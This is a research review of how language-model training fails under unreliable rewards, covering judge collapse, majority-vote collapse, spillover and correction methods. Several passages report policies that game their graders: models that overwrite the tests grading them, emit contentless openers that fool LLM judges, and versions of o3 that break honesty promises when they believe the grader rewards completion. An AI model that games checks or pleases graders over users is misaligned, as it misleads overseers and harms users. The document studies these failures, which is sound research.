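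Small differences in training may determine whether a policy can reach the output. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could cheat by overwriting the test that graded it. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to do this, and their true reward leveled off. In another condition, the experimenters first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the cheat. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed.

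Short outputs are easier for the policy to produce exactly because it has fewer tokens to get right. If it writes each token of a particular text with 99% probability, it produces a 300-token text in full 5% of the time and a five-token phrase 95% of the time. An empty response needs only the token that ends the text.

### Training against a language-model judge

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a collapse, which they came across by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from many subjects. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

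They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with the same opening phrase, one that would normally introduce a solution, and wrote nothing more. A dozen similar phrases made up nearly all the rest. The judge still marked about 90% of these responses correct.

A reference answer should make this mistake almost impossible, since a contentless response has nothing to match it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they gave the judge ten contentless responses, with and without the question in its instructions. On MATH problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 78.7% of the time with the question and 2.8% without it. On factual and commonsense questions from many subjects, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9%. But on open-ended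 reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't cover every case. A seven-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted only 22.1% on MATH with the question, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer.

Estimating how often training collapses takes more than one run. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated training against a yes-or-no judge with ten random seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs collapsed. The judge accepted 13,190 wrong responses from the policy, 88% of which were empty.

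The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance decided whether the loop took hold. The counts of accepted wrong responses also suggest this. Gupta and Joshi report a mean of 655 over ten runs but a median of only 168, so a few runs produced most of the accepted wrong responses.

Li and colleagues trace one MATH run. The policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then its responses shortened rapidly, and by step 170 they were empty. The judge wrongly accepted only 216 of the run's 8,000 responses (2.7%), so the error rate for the whole run, taken alone, would make the judge look fairly reliable.

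### Training against a process reward model

Policies trained against process reward models can collapse too, as one of Tiwari and colleagues' did. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports two runs that started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained on the MATH dataset. In one, a program checked the final answers. In the other, the reward was the product of the step scores from a seven-billion-parameter process reward model. The first policy finished with 71.11% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH-500, and the second with 31.16% and 14.2%. Gupta and Joshi list the GSM8K result as accuracy going from 71.11% to 31.16%, which can be misread as a fall within one run.

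Agrawal and colleagues found that this reward model separated correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. The wrong solutions it scored highly were longer and had more steps than those it scored low, and certain words recurred in them. One of these high-scoring solutions worked through a geometry problem in neat numbered steps. The policy was still producing answers, and its 31% accuracy is well above that of a complete collapse.

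The same reward did little harm in two other cases. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter policy scored 92.00% on GSM8K with the process reward and 92.33% with the answer checker. Agrawal and colleagues trained this policy with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the result doesn't prove that larger policies are safer. In the second, they trained the small policy on only the 2,969 MATH problems for which every sampled answer was still wrong after a pass of ordinary training. It scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the process reward and 49.4% with the answer checker. An unreliable reward can work better than an answer checker that rejects almost everything, because such a checker gives a policy very little to learn from.

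### Rewards from the policy's own majority vote

When a judge provides the reward, the feedback runs only through the policy, because the judge stays the same. In some other methods, the reward changes along with the policy. These methods have the policy answer a problem several times and reward every response that agrees with the most common answer, so they don't need an answer key.

These rewards can be mostly accurate at first. According to Gupta and Joshi, at the start of one experiment only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight attempts give 15 three times and five other wrong answers once each. 15 wins the vote, so three responses get an undeserved reward, but the other five correctly get none. Training then makes 15 more common. Once all eight attempts give 15, all eight rewards are wrong, even though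 the policy now earns the maximum reward.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this process ends with the policy always giving its initial majority answer, assuming that the majority never changes and that every update makes it more common. If each round of training reached its optimum under a KL penalty of weight β, measured from the previous round's policy, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. This helps if the initial majority is right, but makes the error permanent if it is wrong.

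To test whether training corrects mistakes, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confident responses. The policy's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training made the policy more confident in the answer it already preferred.

On a full set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers, but then accuracy fell. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over some 260 steps, even though the proxy reward rose throughout. In another study they cite, the accuracy of the sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

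He and colleagues tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted until around step 1,000. Rewards based on the policy's confidence failed too, but with different bad outputs. Using the product of all the token probabilities as the reward favored very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards that averaged certainty over the tokens led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

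### Why more problems can make it worse

He et al. trained the same model with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

Training on wrong majority answers did little harm when the set of problems was small. When the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, the policy still improved on two competition benchmarks. They think the policy overfits to the problems in a small set, while a large set changes the policy as a whole. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This difference is consistent with their explanation, but a factor of two doesn't explain why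 one run fails completely and the other doesn't.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. In the simplest version of his model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the policy picks plus with probability p. It answers three times and rewards the majority. The average push on the log-odds of plus is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so on each problem the policy moves towards the answer it already gives more often. Ding calls this local sharpening. The effect is strongest when that answer has a probability of 79% and fades as the probability approaches 100%.

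The problems also share parameters. Ding writes the log-odds of problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ measures how strongly. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or answer format.

Suppose half of the problems favor plus with a probability of 62% and half favor minus equally strongly, so their pushes on v cancel. Then sampling noise moves the log-odds of every problem by 0.1 towards plus. The problems that favor plus now push with 0.067 and those that favor minus with only 0.047, so the shift grows. If every problem had favored its answer with 88% instead, the minus side would have pushed harder after the same shift, 0.084 against 0.076, and the shift would have shrunk. The switch from growing to shrinking happens at 79%, where F peaks.

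The outcome is therefore a race. The shared shift has to grow large enough to flip answers before the individual problems pass 79%. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives a push from every problem. A larger N slows down sharpening but doesn't slow the shared shift. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F₀))

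where δ is the size of the initial random shift, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. This fits He and colleagues' experiment, in which a set of 32 problems allowed 600 visits to each problem and a set of 512 allowed fewer than 40.

Ding checked the formula with simulations that included the sampling noise. With λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 536 for a starting preference of 62%, 189 for one of about 54%, and 8,740 for one of 75%. When all preferences started above 79%, no problem's answer changed, even with 16,384 problems. The majority was right on 80% of problems at the start. Well above the critical number, every problem ended up with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the proxy reward reached 0.999. The similarity between 536 and the threshold in the language-model experiment is a coincidence, since λ was a free choice.

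### A test in a small network

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained them briefly with correct labels, then with majority voting alone. An ordinary version of the network showed the predicted pattern. In one set of experiments, it collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

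A second version of the network removed the shared direction. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancels any shift that affects all inputs equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable constant to the output, and with a strong enough coupling, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes this form of collapse, at least in a network with two possible answers.

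The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions from measurements of the initial network agreed with the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The theory also assumes that the coupling between problems changes little during training, but in some networks it changed a great deal. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model.

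The idea may also help explain the collapses against judges, although nobody has tested it there. Unlike a correct solution, an empty response is the same for every problem, so every prompt in the training set pushes the policy towards it.

### Warning signs without correct answers

A developer without an answer key can't see true reward fall, but can monitor the policy's output for signs of collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the KL divergence from the original model surged as responses became shorter, while a run that didn't collapse showed a very different pattern. Such signs can come late. In the MATH run that Li and colleagues traced, empty responses took over within about 20 steps. Responses can also get longer instead of shorter, since process reward models may favor longer solutions and some confidence rewards lead to repetition. A sudden change in length is therefore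 more informative than a short average length.

A proxy reward close to its maximum is weak evidence of collapse, because agreement with the majority also approached 100% in He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems. Entropy is also a poor indicator, since it falls both when a policy settles on wrong answers and when it learns the right ones. Gupta and Joshi advise against using it as a sign of health. High entropy at the start doesn't protect against collapse either. The base models that He and colleagues tested had higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts and collapsed sooner.

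Counting how often the policy gives the same output to different prompts would have caught the contentless openers and the empty responses, but it wouldn't catch every collapse. Ding added a bonus for answering plus and minus equally often. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

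A second reward model can also help expose an inflated score here, as it did in Bai and colleagues' experiment with split preference data. Agrawal and colleagues compared a policy trained on the process reward with one that used the process reward only when the answer checker had rejected every response. The first policy scored 0.51 under the reward model used in training and 0.03 under a different one. The second scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies had nearly the same accuracy on these hard problems, below 2%, so the comparison exposed the inflated score but gave little evidence about which policy solved more problems. Different judges may also make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that judges from several developers accepted the same responses with no content, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provided about as much independent evidence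 as two.

He et al. propose testing a model before the main training by training it briefly with majority voting and recording the step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the true ones, falls below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point gained more from later training with correct answers. Measuring reward accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, although they describe the test as not needing them.

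Average accuracy can hide the damage even when it is measured against an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which average accuracy stayed level or rose, although the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. The average didn't fall because the policies had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

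## When only some prompts are judged well: spillover between regions

When a reward model judges most prompts well and guesses on the rest, the policy's behavior on the rest depends on both the uninformative scores it gets there and what it learns from the other prompts. Training adjusts the same parameters for all prompts, so a policy can get much better or much worse at tax questions even if the only useful feedback is on cooking questions.

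Very few studies have measured spillover directly. The cleanest experiment would take an accurate reward, make it unreliable on a chosen set of prompts, vary the size of that set and the kind of error, and then test the policy separately on both kinds of prompt. Existing experiments do only part of this. Most change the share of wrong labels or replace a weak checker with a better one, then report a single accuracy for all test problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* comes close by comparing training with and without mathematics prompts, but this is a single result.

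### Two prompts and a shared parameter

Suppose a policy trains on one question about cooking, which the reward model judges correctly, and one about tax law, on which it guesses. Write z for the log-odds of a good answer, and let three parameters control them:

z(cooking) = a + s

z(tax) = b + s

Parameter a affects only the cooking answer, b affects only the tax answer, and s affects both. For example, s could represent a habit of checking each claim before stating it. All three start at zero, so the policy answers each question well half the time.

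If only the cooking question produces updates, they raise a and s equally, because z(cooking) depends equally on both. When both reach 1.1, the policy answers the cooking question well 90% of the time. It also answers the tax question well 75% of the time, even though no tax answer has received an informative score.

The same process can do harm. Let s be a habit that improves cooking answers but worsens tax answers, such as giving the usual answer without asking about the person's circumstances. Then z(tax) = b − s, and training lowers the share of good tax answers to 25%.

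In a real network, most parameters affect both questions to some extent. If a small update follows the gradient of z(cooking), then

change in z(tax) = c · ∇z(cooking) · ∇z(tax)

where c is the step size multiplied by the strength of the push, and the last two factors form a dot product. A positive dot product means that the tax answers improve along with the cooking answers, a negative one means that they get worse, and zero means that nothing spills over.

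The tax question's own scores add to this. Coin-flip scores make b and s drift, which also disturbs the cooking answers a little. Scores that consistently favor long answers push both kinds of answer to be longer, and the cooking scores counteract this only if extra length makes the cooking answers worse.

Noise from the guessing region also takes up a growing share of training as the policy improves elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 prompts with eight responses each. A perfect verifier judges the responses to 90 of the prompts, and coin flips judge the responses to the other 10. When the policy solves each problem half the time, nearly every group contains both accepted and rejected responses, so about 10% of the groups that produce updates come from the coin flips. When it solves the well-judged problems 99% of the time, only 7.7% of their groups still produce an update. That leaves about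 seven informative groups and ten random ones, all of which carry equal weight after GRPO's rescaling.

### Signs that training changes something shared

The evidence on how much two real prompts share is mostly indirect. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant component of the weight changes recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. Such a component adds the same pattern to a layer's output for every input, in an amount that depends on the input. Training would therefore affect different prompts in similar ways, although some inputs could receive the pattern with the opposite sign. The finding doesn't show whether badly judged prompts gain or lose.

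*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers used a monitor to detect cheating during training, confined the resulting updates to a separate set of parameters, and then deleted those parameters. This could also prevent forms of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. Detected and undetected cheating must therefore have depended partly on the same parameters, at least in the small models and with the simple monitors they used.

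A trait can also spread without any sharing between prompts, which is easy to confuse with spillover. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In one simulation, a policy chose among 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. GRPO made positively correlated traits more common and negatively correlated ones rarer, as the covariance rule for length would predict.

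The simulated policy had separate probabilities for each prompt, so the trait had to spread on each one independently. A language model could learn the trait on prompts where it accompanies better answers, then show it on prompts where it doesn't. For example, it might learn to use careful-sounding language from correct answers about cooking, then use the same language in wrong answers about tax.

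### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Programming offers a natural experiment because unit tests are strict on some tasks and lax on others. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about a hundred more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks using the original tests as the reward, then repeated the training with the extra tests instead. The runs were otherwise identical, with 400 steps of GRPO, no KL penalty and five random seeds in each condition.

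Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and looked for programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check flagged 77 tasks. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The reward was therefore fairly accurate on most tasks but unreliable on a minority.

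The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other policy. But on 292 tasks kept out of training, it was 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap below 1.5 points, and the result also met that standard in two other small models.

This is good evidence against a large loss, but weaker evidence that the loss was negligible. Both policies improved on the untrained model by only about two points, averaged over all the held-out tasks. Zhang's upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is more than a third of that gain. A larger model trained for longer could also have more opportunity to exploit the tests.

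Little damage appeared partly because correct programs usually still passed, so the lax tests rarely pushed the policy away from correct code. When a group contained both a correct program and a false positive, they received the same advantage. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the tests rewarded only wrong code. Even so, false positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training.

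Zhang found that the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, so the lax tests mainly failed to correct them. The mistakes also didn't converge on one text that the policy could repeat. In the most common persistent type of error, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, a word like "python" triggered acceptance on every problem.

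The extra tests weren't a perfect measure of correctness either. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. Some of the apparent reward inflation therefore came from disagreement between two imperfect checkers.

Training could still have done damage on tasks similar to the badly tested ones. The policy trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind on 47 held-out tasks with the same weakness, while the gap was 0.03 points on 81 held-out tasks without it. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the larger gap, and the pattern didn't replicate cleanly in the other two models. These results justify little more than testing such tasks separately.

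### Wrong answers that the policy already prefers

Zhu and Kang's results in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* look very different, because a wrong reference answer also makes the checker reject correct responses. The table compares the rewards on an affected prompt for four kinds of error, assuming the policy has one common mistake.

| Error | Correct response | Common mistake | Other mistakes |
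|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too lax to catch the common mistake | 1 | 1 | Usually 0 |
| Reference answer copied from the common mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference answer changed at random | 0 | Usually 0 | Usually 0 |
| Coin flip | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

A reference answer copied from the policy's common mistake is worse than a guess because it gives the verifier a negative J on that prompt, and the policy receives the wrong reward often enough to learn from it.

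Zhu and Kang started with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used earlier, containing supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At least 16% of the answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker didn't recognize the format. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on this dataset gave a MATH-500 score within about five points of training on clean data. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, the gap was nine points. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a minority of correct labels had been raising performance on problems outside the training set.

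The loss relative to clean training grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. The test problems weren't in the training data, so the loss must have come through shared parameters. Zhu and Kang didn't report accuracy separately for problems like the mislabeled ones, so we can't tell whether the loss was concentrated on those problems.

The policy learned the wrong answers easily. Its average reward was 149% higher with all-wrong labels than with clean ones, and its responses became shorter and less varied. When it had several attempts at each test problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. With one attempt, it still did slightly better than the untrained model and about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so a policy can evidently learn a useful format even from completely wrong labels.

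Naturally occurring mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected versions. This is strong evidence that real annotation errors matter, but because 62% of the examples had errors, it doesn't show what happens when the reward is accurate on most prompts.

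Randomly altered answers are less harmful as long as enough correct ones remain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) changed the signs of reference answers and added or subtracted small numbers. Training still worked well when 60% of about 1,200 problems had wrong answers. If a policy gives a problem's altered answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a match 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, every reward is zero and the problem produces no update.

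Training with 90% wrong answers gave a worse result than training on one problem with a correct answer. The remaining 120 correct labels should have helped more than one, so the wrong labels must have interfered, either by producing bad updates or by leaving too few useful updates in each batch. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference answer with a random number, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Only accidental matches were then rewarded, and GRPO magnifies such rare rewards.

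### From problems people can check to harder ones

Helpful spillover would be most valuable on hard problems, because judges often fail to recognize correct solutions there. A developer could train the policy on problems with reliable answers and hope that it also improves on problems nobody can check.

The experiment with a single training example gives some reason for hope. If training on one problem improves the policy more than training on 1,200 mostly mislabeled ones, much of what it learns must apply beyond that problem. The policy may have learned to work more carefully, but it may also have learned to finish its answers in the required format. Better formatting would help on problems it could already solve but wouldn't help it solve harder ones.

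A convincing test would train only on easy problems, keep the answers to hard problems hidden until the end, and check whether the policy solves hard problems that it previously failed even after many attempts. The label-noise experiments don't separate problems this way, so their overall gains can't establish that reliable feedback on easy problems will make up for guessing on hard ones.

### Which prompts most need a correct label

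If correct feedback spills over to other prompts, a developer may not need it everywhere. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this with majority voting, which gives some prompts correct labels and others wrong ones. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with true labels, with all the majority-vote labels, and with only the correct majority-vote labels.

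Training on all the majority votes eventually failed, as in He and colleagues' runs, but removing the wrong votes stabilized it. This is one of the most direct tests of spillover, because the rewards on the correctly labeled prompts followed the same rule in both conditions. Learning from those prompts didn't protect the policy from the wrong labels on the others.

Wang and colleagues then asked which wrong labels were most worth correcting. For each prompt, they calculated the responses' advantages with the true label and with the majority-vote label, and measured the distance between the two lists:

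correction value = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage under the true label and Ãᵢ the advantage under the vote. They call this distance the corrective advantage gap.

Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. Under the vote, the wrong responses get +0.77 each and the correct ones get −1.29. The true label reverses every sign, so the distance is 5.66, the largest possible for a group of eight. If the other three had also been wrong, the true label would make every reward zero, and the distance would be only 2.83 because correcting the label would remove a bad update but not add a good one.

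Wang and colleagues compared strategies for choosing which prompts should get a limited number of true labels. Labeling the prompts with the largest distances improved performance the most, and the other strategies, including random selection, still led to collapse. But calculating a prompt's distance requires its true answer, so developers who don't have that answer yet can't use this method to choose which prompts to label.

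The practical version trains two small classifiers to estimate the missing information from features such as response length and how the answers cluster. It keeps votes that are probably right, requests true labels for prompts where a correction would probably change the update most, and drops the rest. With true labels for 20% of the samples, it consistently did better than majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels.

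Other systems combine reliable and unreliable feedback. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports setups that beat full supervision on standard reasoning benchmarks with 10% of the labels. The setups used different methods for different tasks, so the best result doesn't mean 10% will usually be enough. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a policy to check factual claims by asking and answering smaller questions. For claims without a known verdict, they dropped the reward for a correct verdict and used a majority vote in another part of the score. They left the rewards for features such as proper format and varied questions unchanged. With labels for 10% of the claims, the policy still outperformed the paper's baselines.

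The value of a label can also depend on where it comes in a sequence of decisions. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave a learning algorithm a fixed record of past actions but provided rewards in only some situations. The most useful rewards guided the policy along the best route or helped it return after a mistake. Labeling the most common situations worked reasonably well in some environments, but labeling situations at random sometimes worked better because a rare situation could be important.

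Chaudhari and colleagues' algorithm treated missing rewards as zero. When every response in a GRPO group gets zero, those rewards have no effect on the update. In a longer task, however, a zero can hide the negative reward of a dangerous step, and the algorithm may then choose a route through that step. Setting a prompt's reward to zero is equivalent to removing the prompt only when the zero doesn't change how the policy compares actions.

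### When wrong rewards can still produce good policies

Some policies perform well even when every reward they were trained on is wrong, as Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They studied algorithms that learn from a fixed record of past behavior instead of trying new actions. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The resulting policies often performed much better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

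They explain the result with an agent that has to reach a key while avoiding lava. In the recorded data, touching the lava ended an attempt early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings contained the best behavior. The learning algorithm was pessimistic: it assigned low value to anything the data didn't cover. It therefore favored actions that kept the agent within long recordings, and these led the agent to the key under all three kinds of wrong reward.

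This explanation requires both an algorithm that avoids unfamiliar situations and data biased so that staying in familiar ones leads to good results. Li and colleagues warn that a harmful bias in the data could produce bad behavior even with correct rewards. They also found that broader data can make offline learning more sensitive to reward errors, because the algorithm has more ways to behave badly while staying within the data.

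These conditions usually don't hold when a language model is trained with GRPO. The policy writes new responses throughout training, and a reward model may give high scores to unfamiliar ones. A KL penalty works somewhat like pessimism, but if the reference model gives bad tax advice half the time, keeping the policy close to it also preserves the bad advice. Where the reward model is guessing, good behavior would have to come from the reference model or from what the policy learned elsewhere.

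### When the policy learns to please its grader

The shared habits discussed so far have been ones such as checking claims or writing longer answers. A more general habit is to predict what the grader will score highly and produce it. On well-judged prompts, this produces good answers and earns high rewards. Where the grader is unreliable, the same habit could lead the policy to exploit an error that training has never rewarded, if the policy can predict the error.

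Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call behavior that depends on such beliefs reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't easily detect it, because a policy that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that optimizes for helping the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and developer leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

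They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

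Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late version had become more responsive to the documents in general. They used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 tests. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between two parties that weren't graders changed comparatively little. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

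Learning to cheat also seems to make a model more likely to follow a grader's supposed preferences. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted its behavior towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but information attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and o3 gave an even number. They chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

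In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a LessWrong user called vigji tried to replicate the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does make it risky to generalize about reinforcement learning from one training run.

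The variety of the training tasks might explain part of the difference. If 10,000 updates are spread equally over ten kinds of task, 1,000 of them reinforce a habit that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, only ten do. A strategy that works everywhere, such as pleasing the grader, can be reinforced by all 10,000 updates however many kinds of task there are. Similarly, in Ding's model of collapse, every problem contributes to a shared shift.

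*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the diversity are both on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

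Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general account. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

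If the reward model judges tax answers poorly, training on more kinds of prompts that it judges well could improve those answers by strengthening general habits, such as checking a source, or worsen them by strengthening the habit of pleasing the grader. Accuracy on the well-judged prompts wouldn't show which had happened, because both habits earn high rewards there. The developer would have to test the policy on tax questions with an independent source of correct answers.

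## Which remedies work against which kind of guessing

A separate test on tax questions can show a developer that the policy has got worse at them, but it doesn't change the scores that caused the decline. Other remedies change the training signal by rescaling the scores, discarding some of them, or adding new information about which responses are good. Where the reward model is guessing, rescaling or discarding scores can at most limit the damage, and only new information can teach the policy anything beyond what carries over from other prompts.

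### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, a simple formula removes the errors on average. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri and colleagues both use a correction of this kind, which replaces the verdict r (1 or 0) with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

If a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones, J is 0.7, and an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Averaged over the verifier's random errors, a correct response gets exactly 1 and an incorrect one exactly 0, as with a perfect verifier.

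The drawback is variance, because the two possible corrected rewards are 1/J apart. If the verifier errs equally often in both directions, the corrected reward for a given response has a standard deviation of 0.5 at J = 0.7, 5 at J = 0.1 and 50 at J = 0.01, while the average difference between correct and incorrect responses stays at 1. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can help. The verifier then accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, so anything calculated from its verdicts has the same average for both.

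A smaller J also takes more labeled examples to measure. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, 140 correct and 140 incorrect examples are enough to estimate a J of 0.5 to within half its value with 95% confidence. For J = 0.1 the bound requires 3,500 of each, and for J = 0.01 about 350,000. A developer with that many labeled responses could train on them directly.

They tested the correction by flipping verdicts at known rates while training with Dr. GRPO. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. With clean rewards, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

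| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

At J = 0.1, the correction recovers 31% of the loss for Qwen and 12% for Llama. When J is 0.5 or higher, the corrected Llama runs beat the clean one, which removing noise can't explain. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the false-positive rate cancels and the correction only divides the advantages by J. This makes the step larger and the KL penalty relatively weaker, and the clean run might have gained from the same change.

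Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction entirely when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation under clean rewards. With two real reward models, this raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points. They also tried the correction with the ordinary divisor, a combination that, by their algebra, leaves every advantage unchanged. Accuracy still fell 3.7 points with one reward model and rose 0.8 points with the other, so chance differences between runs could account for the 2.7- and 2.8-point gains.

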